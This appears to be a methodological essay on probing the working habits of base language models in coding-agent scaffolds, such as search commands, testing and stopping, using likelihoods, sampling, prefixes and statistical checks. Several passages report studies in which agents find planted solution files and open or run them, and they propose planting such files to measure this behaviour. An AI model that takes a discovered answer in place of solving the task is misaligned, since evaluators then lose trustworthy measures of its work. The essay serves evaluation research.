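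A simple measure of when a model stops searching is the number of searches it makes after the answer first appears in a result. A model that answers immediately scores zero. Runs that reach the step limit without an answer need a separate label, because they don't show that the model prefers thorough checking. The test also needs a second version in which the first result is incomplete. A model that always stops after one search would look efficient in the first version but answer incorrectly in the second, while a model that reads the results would behave differently across the two versions.

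The scaffold should give the model a clear way to finish, such as an `<answer>` tag, and accept the first answer even if it comes early. A rule that rejects premature submissions, like the one in ASAP, would hide any tendency to answer without checking.

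## Measuring preferences without running a whole task

A complete run contains only one first search and one first edit, and many base models never get that far. With a recorded trajectory, an experimenter can stop at any point and study the model's next action. The experimenter can calculate the probability the model assigns to a recorded action, have it pick from a list, or let it write its own continuation. Yu and colleagues used all three methods to predict which base models would do well after post-training, because most of the models they tried solved nothing from the task statement alone. With some changes, the same methods can show which of several workable actions a model prefers.

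### Three probes at the decisive step

Yu and colleagues collected successful runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, and located the *decisive step* in each. This is the first edit after which the task's tests pass:

T* = min { T in C : V(P≤T) = 1 }

C is the set of steps that change code, P≤T is the combined effect of all changes up to step T, and V is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. To find T*, the researchers replay the run in a fresh container and test the code partway through. They halve the range of candidate steps with each test, which saves test runs but assumes that once the code passes, it will keep passing.

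In the timeout run that wrote `60s` by mistake, the decisive step is turn 8, where the model rewrote the whole configuration file with the correct value. The edit in turn 6 doesn't count because the tests still failed after it.

All three probes show the base model everything that happened before the decisive step. The first probe, Decisive-Action BPB, is the recorded edit's score in bits per byte:

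BPB = −(sum of log₂ p(tⱼ | all earlier tokens)) ÷ (number of bytes scored)

The sum covers the tokens tⱼ of the recorded response, including any explanation the agent wrote alongside the command. A lower score means a more probable response. Models split text into tokens differently, so dividing by bytes makes their scores comparable.

The score counts the tool's name and arguments but not the surrounding JSON keys, braces and quotation marks, which remain in the model's input. Excluding this formatting made the score agree better with later performance for all three collections of trajectories. The improvement was largest for SWE-bench Verified, where the decisive edit often comes early.

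The second probe, Patch MCQ, is a multiple-choice test. Each question shows the recorded edit beside three edits by other models that fail the same tests. The base model reasons for up to 1,000 tokens, then answers with a letter. Each question appears in four orders, so that every edit takes every letter once, and the model's answer is the edit with the highest average probability. On 756 questions from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the ten base models scored between 28.7% and 50.8%, compared with 25% for guessing.

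The third probe, prefix-conditioned pass@K, is the test with recorded openings described earlier. The model writes up to three steps of its own, and any edit that passes the tests counts as a solution. With 32 attempts per task, the ten models each solved between 2.5% and 45.8% of 120 DeepSWE tasks at least once.

BPB and sampling can score an unusual but correct edit differently. At turn 8 of the timeout run, a model might put most of its probability on a short `sed` command that removes the stray `s`. That would fix the problem and get full credit under sampling, but the model could still get a poor BPB because the recorded agent rewrote the file instead.

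### How well the probes predict later success

Yu and colleagues ranked the ten base models by each probe and compared the rankings with the scores of the models' post-trained versions. These are the Spearman correlations:

| Probe | Trajectories from DeepSWE, scores on SWE-bench Verified | Trajectories and scores both from SWE-bench Verified | Trajectories from DeepSWE, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
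|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive-Action BPB | 0.964 | 0.915 | 0.833 |
| Patch MCQ | 0.867 | 0.903 | 0.796 |
| Prefix-conditioned pass@32 | 0.951 | 0.906 | 0.930 |

With ten models, swapping three separate pairs of neighbours in the ranking would produce a correlation of 0.964. (An appendix gives 0.80 and 0.93 for the second and third DeepSWE probes, but those figures match the Terminal-Bench column and are probably a copying error.) The best ordinary coding benchmark in the comparison, RepoBench XFirst, had a correlation of 0.830. HumanEval, which tests models on writing single functions, had a correlation of −0.394.

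The choice of step made a modest difference. Averaging BPB over every step of the DeepSWE trajectories gave 0.915, while using only the decisive step gave 0.964. Yu and colleagues argue that agreement with earlier actions mainly measures how well a model imitates the agent that produced the trajectory.

The correlations have no confidence intervals, and each developer post-trained its models in its own way, so a strong base model could have ended up with a weak recipe or the reverse. To reduce this problem, the researchers fine-tuned three of the base models on the same data for 1,000 steps, or 16.8 billion tokens. The probe scores below come from trajectories on SWE-Pro, another software benchmark:

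| Base model | SWE-bench Verified after shared tuning, % | Decisive-Action BPB | Patch MCQ, % | Prefix-conditioned pass@32, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 28.5 | 0.149 | 33.4 | 13.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 53.1 | 0.100 | 34.4 | 34.6 |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 61.2 | 0.092 | 36.2 | 46.9 |

All three probes ranked the three models correctly. But a random ranking would be correct one time in six, and the probes are not independent tests because they use the same models and trajectories. With DeepSWE trajectories, BPB and Patch MCQ each reversed one pair. The check is consistent with the main result but adds little evidence for it.

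### Turning trajectories into questions

*APTBench* had already used recorded work to test base models, with 3,727 questions on software and 2,255 on web research. In some questions, the model sees the steps so far and must give the best next plan. In others, it must complete the next command, locate a bug, or choose a patch, a test or a fix for an installation error.

For questions about setting up a repository, a language model creates wrong answers by removing steps from the correct plan, reordering them or adding harmful ones. For questions about fixing an issue, the wrong plans are ones the agent followed later in the same run. The wrong patches are language models' failed attempts to solve the issue.

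Next-command questions accept only one answer, which limits what they can show about a model's habits. In one example, the model sees a setup plan and six commands that create an environment and install packages. The last two are `pip install omegaconf` and `pip install PyYAML`, and the expected answer is `pip install requests`. The plan doesn't mention `requests`. A model that installs another required package first, or writes `python -m pip install requests`, gets no credit. The question therefore tests whether the model reproduces one repository's instructions. The paper uses multiple-choice questions for web research because, as it acknowledges, several next steps are often plausible there.

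Yu and colleagues audited all 1,682 questions in four of the software categories. They called a question invalid if its official answer was wrong or if another option was also right.

| Question type | Questions | Invalid | Correlation with post-trained SWE-bench Verified scores (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a patch | 232 | 27.2% | 0.830 |
| Choose the next repair plan | 243 | 33.3% | 0.806 |
| Choose a test | 1,060 | 42.5% | 0.316 |
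| Handle an installation error | 147 | 90.5% | 0.770 |
| All four | 1,682 | 43.2% | not given |

In one invalid question, two options contained the same sentence, "I need to run the script again," but only one counted as correct. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the auditors were proposing a rival test and relied on automated review, although they ran code and inspected repositories where necessary.

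Despite these faults, the average *APTBench* software score correlated at 0.879 with the ten models' later performance, slightly above the 0.867 for Patch MCQ with DeepSWE trajectories. Even the error-handling questions, nine tenths of which were invalid, reached 0.770. A flawed question can still separate strong models from weak ones if the strong models are better at guessing what the question writer intended. A high correlation therefore supports using a test to predict success, but doesn't show that the test measures the skill it is named after.

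### Why predicting success is different from measuring a habit

Suppose two base models both produce a working edit in 40% of samples, but one nearly always uses `sed` and the other nearly always rewrites the file. Their Pass@K is the same. BPB tends to be lower for the model that shares the recorded agent's method, but a single low score could mean either that the model prefers that method or that it predicts code well in general. Qin and colleagues make the related objection that scores based on likelihoods and fixed questions assess recorded examples, not behaviour the model generates itself.

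Patch MCQ is even further from measuring habits because three of its four options fail. Choosing the fourth shows that the model can recognise a working edit, but not which of several working edits it would write.

The decisive step is also a poor place to look for most habits, because by then the agent has already searched the code, read files and perhaps reproduced the bug. Many differences in working style would appear in those earlier steps, which Yu and colleagues had good reason to leave out when predicting success.

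Likelihoods can still reveal how a model behaves if the analysis keeps the scores for individual actions. Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, had 100 open-weight models score the same 500 recorded runs of ALFWorld, the text game about household chores. For each of the 10,388 steps, they took the log-probability of the recorded action and subtracted the model's average over all steps:

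zₛ = log p(action at step s) − average of log p over all steps

This removes the model's overall confidence and leaves a pattern of which actions it favours in which situations. Models with similar patterns are close together on the resulting map. The researchers then ran all 100 models on 50 different ALFWorld tasks to see whether neighbours on the map behaved alike.

A model's action sequences were closer to those of its five nearest neighbours than to those of the remaining models, by 0.88 standard deviations. When neighbours were chosen by average log-probability, the difference was only 0.18. Similar success rates and model sizes don't fully explain the result, because a difference of 0.61 remained after the researchers controlled for both. In the three other environments they tried, the effect was weaker after these controls and disappeared on some measures.

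The pattern also predicted success better than the average did. When the researchers left out one model at a time and estimated its ALFWorld success rate from its neighbours on the map, the estimates had a correlation of 0.88 with the actual rates, compared with 0.20 for estimates from average log-probability. Average BPB was a much better predictor in the NVIDIA study, but the two studies' models and tasks differ too much to say why.

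The map shows which models act alike, but not which habits they share. To find those habits, an experimenter would have to compare the probabilities of particular actions at individual steps.

### Comparing two commands

A habit probe therefore needs different stopping points and options. Good stopping points include the moments before a first search, before an edit and after a failed test. At each one, the experimenter lists several actions and runs each from a saved copy of the container to confirm that it works. The model then scores all the actions after the same preceding text.

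For an invented example, take the timeout task at the shell prompt, just before the first search. The container has both `grep` and `rg`, a newer search program, and either would find the line. The counts include the line break that ends each command:

| Command | Length in bytes | Total bits | Bits per byte | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `grep -rn "timeout" app` | 23 | 23 | 1.0 | about 1 in 8.4 million |
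| `rg timeout .` | 13 | 19.5 | 1.5 | about 1 in 740,000 |

The `grep` command has the lower bits per byte, so someone using that measure would conclude that the model prefers it. But the model has to write the whole command, and the probability of doing so depends on the total:

p(`rg` command) ÷ p(`grep` command) = 2⁻¹⁹·⁵ ÷ 2⁻²³ = 2³·⁵ ≈ 11.3

The model is about 11 times likelier to write the `rg` command. The `grep` command is more predictable per byte, but it has ten more bytes. Dividing by length hides that extra cost. (The line break needs to be part of the score because, without it, the figure for `rg timeout .` would also cover longer commands that begin the same way, such as `rg timeout . | head`.)

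Total probability is therefore the right measure for comparing actions within one model, while bits per byte is for comparing models on the same text. For a single command, bits per byte ranks models the same way total bits would, since the command's length is the same for all of them. It is useful when an experimenter averages over many texts and doesn't want the longest to dominate the average.

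Comparing the gap in bits between two commands across models separates preference from general familiarity with shell commands, much as subtracting the average does in the behaviour map. Suppose a second model gives the `grep` command 20 bits and the `rg` command 18. These are about 0.87 and 1.38 bits per byte, both lower than the first model's figures, so the second model predicts both commands better. But the gap between the commands is only 2 bits, which makes `rg` 4 times as likely as `grep`, compared with 11 times for the first model. The second model therefore has a weaker preference for this `rg` command, even though it assigns it a higher probability than the first model does.

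### Adding up equivalent spellings

The factor of 11 applies only to those two exact strings. Many other strings would run the same search with the same program, and a model can prefer `grep` but rarely put its search term in double quotation marks. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) describes this problem for multiple-choice questions. If the right answer is listed as "computer" but the model is more likely to write "PC", the two words split the probability and the right answer looks less likely than it should.

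The remedy for a habit probe is to add up the probabilities of all spellings of the same action. Continuing the invented example with the first model:

| Command | Total bits | Probability per ten million |
|---|---|---|
| `grep -rn timeout app` | 18 | 38.1 |
| `grep -rn 'timeout' app` | 19 | 19.1 |
| `grep -rn "timeout" app` | 23 | 1.2 |
| **Sum for `grep`** | | **58.4** |
| `rg timeout .` | 19.5 | 13.5 |
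| `rg timeout` | 20.5 | 6.7 |
| **Sum for `rg`** | | **20.2** |

With these spellings included, `grep` is nearly three times as likely as `rg`, which reverses the earlier conclusion. The sum must use probabilities, because adding bits would multiply the probabilities.

Holtzman and colleagues propose a different correction, which reweights each answer by how probable it already is in that kind of task. This makes sense when the goal is to find the correct answer, but it could remove a habit from the measurement. If a model writes `grep` at almost any shell prompt, that tendency is part of what the experimenter wants to measure.

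Fujikawa and colleagues include the summation in their definition of an action's probability:

p(action) = sum of p(token sequence) over all sequences that amount to that action

This also covers cases where different tokens can produce the same characters, for example `grep` as one token or as `gr` followed by `ep`. In practice, their likelihood scores use only the standard token sequence, which they list as a limitation of their comparison of whole runs.

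Listing spellings by hand can leave some out. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), unlisted strings can be ignored when their total probability is smaller than the gap between the two leading options. The invented example falls far short of this condition because all five commands together have a probability below 1 in 100,000, so the table omits almost everything the model might write. The unlisted commands could easily reverse the order again.

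Scoring only the program's name avoids much of this problem. The probability that the command begins with `grep` followed by a space includes every way of continuing it, whatever the options, quotation marks or folder. The same calculation for `rg` shows which of the two programs the model is more likely to start with, and by how much. This method misses searches that begin with another program, such as `cat app/*.py | grep timeout`, and it counts `grep` commands that look for something else.

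### Sampling the next action

Sampling is the best check on an incomplete list. The experimenter has the model write one command from the same stopping point several hundred times, at a temperature of 1 and with no top-p cutoff, and sorts the commands by what they do. This groups different spellings of the same action without anyone having to predict them. If 120 of 400 samples search with `grep` and 20 with `rg`, the model prefers `grep` by about six to one at that point. The other 260 samples show what it does instead of using either one.

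Scoring works better than sampling for rare actions. A command with a probability of 1 in 740,000 will almost certainly not appear in 400 samples, but one calculation shows how its probability compares with that of an alternative. Scoring also avoids sampling error, but each result applies to only one stopping point. Testing whether the preference holds more generally requires many stopping points from different tasks.

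The prompt for these samples should leave out the NVIDIA study's request for exactly one edit. Writing the first characters of an action for the model is acceptable only if every option can still follow them. For example, an opening shell tag still allows both `grep` and `rg` but rules out a separate search tool.

Asking the model to choose from a list is the least direct method. Yu and colleagues compared two ways of answering the same Patch MCQ questions. In one, the model saw all four edits and gave a letter. In the other, each edit was scored separately by BPB, and the edit with the lowest BPB counted as the model's answer. The two methods' rankings of the ten models correlated at only 0.543 on the DeepSWE questions and 0.322 on those from SWE-bench Verified. The lowest-BPB method barely beat guessing on DeepSWE, with scores between 26.2% and 28.3%. A model's choice of letter therefore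 can't replace a measurement of how likely it is to write an action. For example, a model might pick `rg` from a list because many documents recommend it, but still type `grep`.

The order of the options can also affect the result. On the DeepSWE questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base led Hy3-Preview-Base by 45.6% to 42.7% when the options were in a single order. Averaged over four orders, Hy3 was slightly ahead, at 50.8% to 50.3%. Experimenters who give the model a list of options should rotate them in the same way and report its choices separately from the commands it writes.

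With any of these methods, the recorded text before the stopping point may describe a situation that the base model would never reach. A preference measured after twelve turns by GPT-5.6 Sol might never affect the base model's own runs. If the base model can work in a scaffold, the experimenter can take some stopping points from its own trajectories and check whether the preference is the same there. A model that solves nothing on its own may still produce a few usable opening turns, so the experimenter can study its first search without putting another agent's turns before it.

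## Checking whether the probe itself produced the habit

A base model that searches with `grep` in 90% of its runs may prefer `grep`, or it may be copying a `grep` command from the example steps in its prompt. The scaffold's tools, the wording of the task, the choice of which runs to count and an overloaded server can also produce a regular pattern. An experimenter can test each explanation by changing the suspected cause while keeping the tasks the same, then comparing how often the habit appears. Qin and colleagues' robustness tests on ASAP compare success rates, not commands, so they don't show whether the probe produced the habit.

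### Copying from the example steps

The most direct test is to swap a command in the prefix for an equivalent one. Suppose the prefix for the timeout task includes a search for something unrelated to the timeout, so the model still has to do a search of its own. One version of the prefix uses `grep -rn`, another uses `rg -n`, and a third lists a directory instead of searching. The two searches should show the same output, since otherwise the model might be reacting to the output and not the command. Invented results for the model's first search could look like this:

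| Search command in the prefix | Model uses `grep` | Model uses `rg` | Model uses something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| `grep` | 90% | 4% | 6% |
| none | 75% | 10% | 15% |
| `rg` | 58% | 36% | 6% |

Swapping the example changes the rate for `grep` by 32 points, so the model does copy from the example. But `grep` still leads after an `rg` example, which copying can't explain. If the bottom row had shown 10% for `grep` and 84% for `rg`, the model would mostly be repeating the last search program it saw, and the row without a search would be the only evidence of a preference. That row is also the closest substitute for a run without a prefix when a model can't begin the task on its own, because the borrowed steps still show it how to write an action.

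The model's first search is the clearest evidence of its habits, because once it has written `grep`, that command is also in its context and later uses may copy earlier ones.

For workflows, the experimenter can reorder the steps in the prefix. One version runs the tests before reading the code, and the other reads the code first. Both give the model the same information, so if it tests before editing more often after one of them, the order of the steps is probably the reason. However, the reasoning lines have to be rewritten to fit the new order, and they may influence the model more than the commands do.

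An experiment with post-trained agents suggests why. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions in the environments of agents working on three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, where the solution was a file called `solution.sh`, the agents found it in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50%. When the researchers put the solution in the task prompt or the agent's first reasoning step, agents worked it into their plans and succeeded much more often. The borrowed reasoning in an ASAP prefix is in the same position as that first reasoning step. If base models respond similarly, a plan written there will affect the run more than the same information in a command's output.

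Using prefixes by several authors, including a person, can test whether the base model is copying habits that post-trained models share. All of ASAP's prefixes come from post-trained models, including the replacements that GLM-5.3-Flash wrote. If these models all tend to begin with `ls` and `grep`, switching between them won't reveal that the base model is copying them. A developer could write other prefixes by working through the opening steps of each task in a terminal and adding a line of reasoning before each command. These prefixes would also reflect their author's habits, but those habits wouldn't come from agent training.

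Each task should have a prefix from every author. ASAP uses only one prefix per task, which makes it hard to separate the author's influence from the task's. The same tasks should also run with no prefix, even if the model solves none of them that way, because its opening commands are still evidence of its habits.

### The scaffold and its tools

Switching scaffolds can greatly change an individual model's result while largely preserving the ranking of models. The six base models' rankings in SWE-agent and OpenHands correlate at 0.89, but Qwen3.5-9B rises from 21.85% to 32.95%. A scaffold can also change how a model works without changing its success rate.

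Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, tested this on three post-trained models, Qwen3-Coder-30B, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They built six sets of tools with similar capabilities:

- a shell only
- a shell with simple tools for searching, viewing and editing files
- a shell with a search tool that accepts plain English
- Python only
- a shell with a tool for recording hypotheses
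- a shell with a scratchpad for reasoning

Each model attempted 65 software issues ten times each with every set, for a total of 11,700 runs. Each model's success rate was similar across the six sets, but several aspects of its behaviour changed.

With only Python, the agents needed 41.6% fewer steps than with the shell because they combined several operations in one block of code. Of 100 sampled Python actions, 97 did something that agents with only a shell also do, through ordinary commands or a script. An experimenter who measured step counts in just one of these setups could mistake an effect of the interface for a habit of working in small or large steps.

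The plain-English search tool led agents to read a more varied set of files across repeated attempts. The average difference between attempts in their early searches also rose, from 0.63–0.69 to 0.85–0.87, on a scale where 0 means identical searches and 1 means nothing in common. Some of this increase may be automatic, since English offers more ways to word the same request than a `grep` pattern does. But the agents also reached over 11% more of the relevant files, so the tool changed more than the wording of their searches, though their final patches changed much less.

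The simple file tools made the weakest model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, more consistent. The chance that nine attempts at an issue would all succeed rose from 2.0% to 9.4%. With only a shell, the model broke the code with a faulty edit 1.64 times per run and wrote 0.96 malformed commands. The file tools reduced these figures to 0.19 and 0.01, and its patches became much more alike. Some of the variety in its shell runs therefore probably came from mistakes. Base models tend to make more formatting mistakes than tuned ones, so an experimenter should rule out mistakes as the cause before calling a base model's working style varied.

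Adding even one tool can suppress a behaviour. Engländer and colleagues ran two post-trained models on SWE-bench Verified tasks containing a planted solution file, first with a shell and then with `str_replace_editor` as well. The models solved more tasks with the editor, but were less likely to open the solution after coming across it. This happened for both models in both scaffolds. The agents saw the file in over 87.9% of runs in every setup, so the editor wasn't simply keeping them from finding it.

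One of the two models had been fine-tuned only on shell trajectories, and the editor still reduced its use of discovered solutions by 13.7% to 48.3% of the original rate. Engländer and colleagues suggest that the pattern comes from pretraining, but it could also come from earlier post-training, because they fine-tuned the model from Command A Reasoning, which Cohere had already post-trained.

Measuring "environmental curiosity", the tendency to investigate unexpected finds, has been described as an open problem for base models because they can't act as agents. The ASAP results show that some base models can. An experimenter could plant a solution file and count how often a base model opens it after seeing it in a directory listing. The listing should come from the model's own command, because if the file appears in the borrowed steps and their author ignores it, the prefix gives the model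 an example of ignoring it.

Reasoning length also matters. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used 18% of the solutions it discovered at its low reasoning setting and 46% at its high one. Two scaffolds with different limits on reasoning could therefore produce different habit rates even with the same tools.

A habit probe should use at least two scaffolds and classify the commands from all of them with the same software. Each scaffold has to leave open the choice being measured. For example, a scaffold with a dedicated search tool can still show whether a model searches before editing, but if the model uses that tool, the probe can't record a choice between `grep` and `rg`.

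### The wording of the task

Small changes in wording can decide whether a model uses a tool. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, gave six instruction-tuned models questions in five domains and worded each question in five ways. One question was how many heavy atoms a molecule contains. Qwen3-8B called the relevant tool under four of the wordings and answered correctly each time. Under the fifth, which showed the molecule before the question, it counted the atoms itself instead of calling the tool and got the answer wrong.

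For each pair of models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much the gap in accuracy changed across wordings:

spread = (largest accuracy difference under any wording) − (smallest accuracy difference under any wording)

The differences between models are signed, so a large spread can mean that two models swap places. For molecules, the median spread was 0.17 when models had to call the tools themselves and 0.02 when the prompt already contained the tool's answer. The models used the answer reliably when they had it, and most of the instability came from whether they called the tools. With tools, 4 of the 15 pairs of models swapped places by a clear margin when the wording changed, compared with none when the models reasoned without tools.

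The researchers then changed other parts of the molecule test. The table shows the average share of questions on which a model called a tool, followed by the difference between its highest and lowest rates across the five wordings:

| Setup | Qwen3-8B: average, % (range, points) | Phi-4: average, % (range, points) | Llama 3.1 8B: average, % (range, points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84 (43) | 50 (27) | 89 (22) |
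| Instruction on answer format removed | 83 (35) | 68 (21) | 95 (8) |
| Second description of the tools | 97 (7) | 94 (6) | 100 (0) |
| Third description of the tools | 88 (34) | 64 (30) | 98 (11) |
| First answer without a call refused | 99 (1) | 77 (14) | 91 (21) |
| Half of the tool's answers wrong | 84 (42) | 49 (25) | 89 (23) |

A prompt's wording can change how often a model calls a tool, and the cause differs between models. On a set of questions about graphs, Llama called a tool nearly every time under one wording and less than a third of the time under another. Removing the instruction on how to format the answer reduced that range from 69 percentage points to 9, but the same change had little effect on the ranges for Qwen and Phi-4. Which wordings encouraged calling also varied widely across the six models, so no single wording is neutral for all of them.

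The second tool description gets every model to call the tool almost every time. This nearly eliminates the effect of wording, but it also hides almost all of the differences between the models, so a stable rate isn't necessarily a better measure of preference. A probe needs a setup in which models call the tool on some questions but not others, even though the wording will then matter more.

All of these models were instruction-tuned, and the experimenters don't know how much a base model's choices would change. A base model is probably sensitive to different things, because it responds to the kind of document the text resembles. The timeout task could open as a task line ("raise the request timeout from 30 to 60 seconds"), a bug report ("requests fail after 30 seconds") or a commit message ("increase timeout to 60s"). None of the versions should contain a verb that names a tool or a method,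 such as "search" or "run". It is best to write them before seeing any results and publish the habit rate for each one.

Five wordings are too few to show the full range. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used ten wordings for the molecule questions, the typical spread between models was 2.88 times as large as with five.

### Runs and turns missing from the count

Counting only the commands a scaffold can parse favours commands that are easy to write. Suppose a model attempts 70 searches with `grep` and 30 with Python, and quoting mistakes make one `grep` search and ten Python searches unparsable. That is an 11% failure rate, like that of Qin and colleagues' internal model after general pretraining. Python would then account for 20 of the 89 parsable searches, or 22%, although the model tried it 30% of the time.

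This also distorts comparisons between checkpoints. If a later checkpoint makes the same choices without the formatting mistakes, Python's measured share rises from 22% to 30%. Training improved only the model's formatting, but the rise looks like a change in preference.

Reading the unparsable turns usually shows which program the model was trying to use. Where it doesn't, the experimenter can calculate the rate twice, counting all the unclear cases first as one option and then as the other. In this example, Python's share would be between 20% and 31%, a range that includes the true value.

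Keeping only successful runs distorts the measured rate in a different way. Suppose a model tests its final edit in half of its runs, and succeeds in 60% of those but 20% of the others. In 100 runs, it succeeds 30 times with a test and 10 times without one, so it appears to test its work in 75% of the 40 successful runs. The filter inflates the rate whether testing helped the model succeed or the model simply tested more often on easy tasks.

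Technical limits can also remove runs. Yu and colleagues had to drop recorded openings that were too long for a model's server. The longest openings came from the tasks that the original agent had explored most, so the remaining sample contained less exploration. They compared models only on the openings that every model completed. This makes the comparison fairer, but the results still don't cover the dropped tasks.

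A probe's record should account for every run started: how many ended in a server fault, how many had unparsable turns, in how many the choice never came up, and how many went into the habit rate.

### Faults in servers and containers

A server fault can look just like a model taking no action. One of Yu and colleagues' models scored zero because of an overloaded server, but scored 0.347 in the clean rerun. When a request ran out of retries, it returned nothing, and the run ended with only the edits from the recorded opening. Across their runs, scores needed larger corrections where the servers had refused more requests.

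In a habit probe, the same fault could look like a tendency to give up early. Faults may also affect some actions more than others. A long Python script takes longer to generate than a short `grep` command, so a time limit on requests would interrupt scripts more often.

Yu and colleagues' scaffold treats a turn it can't parse as an error, because the agent program would take an empty action as the end of the task. It also distinguishes a failed test from one that couldn't run. To check their replay system, they replayed recorded runs through the decisive edit and confirmed that this reproduced the original patch. A habit probe can similarly replay a known run in each container and compare the outputs.

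Saved containers need particular care. Yu and colleagues save both the files and the conversation so that they don't have to repeat the same opening steps for every attempt. If they restored only the conversation, the model would read about edits that weren't in the files. It might then reopen the files or repeat the edits, which would look like a habit of double-checking but would be a sensible response to the fault. Saving a container also stops any program running in the background, so when the opening steps leave one running, they replay those steps for every attempt instead of restoring a saved container.

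Even without a fault, repeated runs can differ. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski always chose the most probable token, which should give the same output each time. When they repeated whole question sets, up to 7% of answers changed in three multiple-choice sets and 49% in a set about financial tables. The spreads between models moved by at most 0.036, so the overall comparisons were much more stable than the individual answers. Repeating some of the runs on another day shows whether a habit rate also stays stable when individual answers change.

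### Repeated runs on the same task

Eight runs on one task give less information than one run on each of eight tasks. If a repository has a file called `timeouts.py`, a model may open it directly in all eight runs, whatever its usual search method. The within-task correlation, r, measures how much runs on the same task resemble each other. It is 0 if they are no more alike than runs on different tasks, and 1 if all runs on a task have the same result. With m runs per task,

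effective number of runs = total runs ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Suppose an experimenter runs a model eight times on each of 100 tasks, it searches with `grep` in 40% of runs, and r is 0.5. The 800 runs carry as much information as 800 ÷ 4.5, or about 178, independent ones. The standard error is

√(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 178) ≈ 0.037

or 3.7 percentage points. Treating all 800 runs as independent would give 1.7 points. The 95% interval is therefore about 33% to 47%, not 37% to 43%.

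Spreading the same 800 runs over more tasks reduces the error:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Effective number of runs | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 | 94 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 8 | 178 | 3.7 |
| 200 | 4 | 320 | 2.7 |
| 800 | 1 | 800 | 1.7 |

With only 100 tasks, no number of repeats could bring the error below about 3.5 points.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for success rates. Qin and colleagues' results make it possible to estimate r, because the chance that two runs on a task both succeed is 2 × pass@1 − pass@2. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in SWE-agent, pass@1 is 34.23% and pass@2 is 42.82%, so both runs succeed 25.64% of the time. If runs on the same task were no more alike than any others, the figure would be 0.3423², or 11.72%. This gives

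r = (0.2564 − 0.1172) ÷ (0.3423 × 0.6577) ≈ 0.62

The same calculation gives values between 0.28 and 0.62 for the six base models in that scaffold. The correlation could be higher or lower for habits than for success, so researchers have to estimate it from each probe's own runs.

Tests for copying, scaffold effects and wording should use the same tasks in every condition, so that differences between tasks largely cancel out. In the example with 100 tasks and eight runs each, the difference between two prefixes would have a standard error of about 5.2 points if each prefix had its own set of tasks. If both used the same tasks and the change of prefix affected every task equally, the standard error would be about 1.7 points. Real effects vary between tasks, so the standard error will usually be between these two values.

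A simple way to estimate the standard error of the mean difference is to calculate the difference for each task and divide the standard deviation of those differences by the square root of the number of tasks. Another is to resample whole tasks, with all their runs, many times and see how much the result varies. If many tasks come from the same repository, resampling whole repositories is safer.

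### The minimum set of checks

| Possible cause | Smallest useful check | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Prefixes with two equivalent commands, and one prefix with neither | The habit rate after each prefix |
| Author of the prefix | Openings from two model families and a person, plus runs with no prefix | The rate for each author and for no prefix |
| Scaffold | Two scaffolds that both leave the choice open | Both rates, the tool descriptions and the length limits |
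| Wording | Five wordings chosen in advance | The full text of each, with its rate |
| Selection | A record of every run started | The number lost at each stage, and the rate with unclear cases assigned each way |
| Infrastructure | A replayed run in each container, and a repeat of some runs on another day | The number of faults, and both sets of rates |
| Sampling | At least 100 tasks, with the same tasks in every condition | The number of tasks, the runs per task, and an error estimate that treats the task as the unit |

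Some of these checks don't need complete runs. An experimenter studying a model's first search can stop each run as soon as the search appears and use the saved budget to run more tasks. Habits that appear late in a run, such as testing the final edit, need full runs, so it makes sense to test the prefix and the wording on the first search before starting them.

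## Comparing a base model with its agent-tuned version

Suppose a base model tests its code in 77% of runs and its agent-tuned version does so in 99%. The 22-point difference may not all come from a stronger testing habit, because tuning may also have made the model better at formatting commands or more persistent, and the two models probably ran in different scaffolds.

### Four possible results

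| After tuning, the habit is | What this suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Tuning was not needed to create it | The tuning data taught the same habit again |
| Strengthened | Tuning was not needed to create it, but may have amplified it | The tuned model makes fewer formatting mistakes, or works for longer and has more chances to show it |
| Weakened | Tuning discouraged it or taught a replacement | The situation comes up less often, or the new scaffold offers another tool |
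| Seen only after tuning | Tuning may have created it | The probe failed to bring it out of the base model |

If a base model already has a habit, tuning wasn't needed to create it, but the tuned model didn't necessarily inherit it. If every trajectory in the tuning data uses `grep` to search, even a base model with no preference for `grep` would probably prefer it after tuning.

Failing to find a habit in the base model is weaker evidence than finding one, because a small change to the prompt can bring out behaviour that seemed to be missing. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), Olmo-3-7B solved 51.6% of coding problems with no cue, 62.4% when the answer began with a paragraph break, and 70.0% when "Okay" followed the break. For one model, the researchers' search for useful cues did not find "Okay", although the word opens that model's training traces and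 raised its accuracy from 17.2% to 45.8%. No cue they tried helped Llama-3.1-8B much. A failed search like this can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that nobody has found the right cue.

A probe can also miss a rare behaviour that would appear during reinforcement learning. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent for 126 steps with 512 attempts per step, or about 64,500 attempts. A behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs would appear about 65 times in that many attempts, even if training never made it more common. A probe of 300 runs would miss it 74% of the time.

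### ASAP's base and post-trained models

Qin and colleagues compared two base models with their post-trained versions on SWE-bench Verified. The figures are percentages of runs, except that re-editing counts only runs with a failed test:

| Measure | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B: base | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B: post-trained | MiMo-V2.5: base | MiMo-V2.5: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 34.23 | 49.40 | 37.70 | 74.00 |
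| Made a valid source edit | 69.99 | 79.41 | 62.12 | 96.34 |
| Ran tests | 85.90 | 96.80 | 76.80 | 99.77 |
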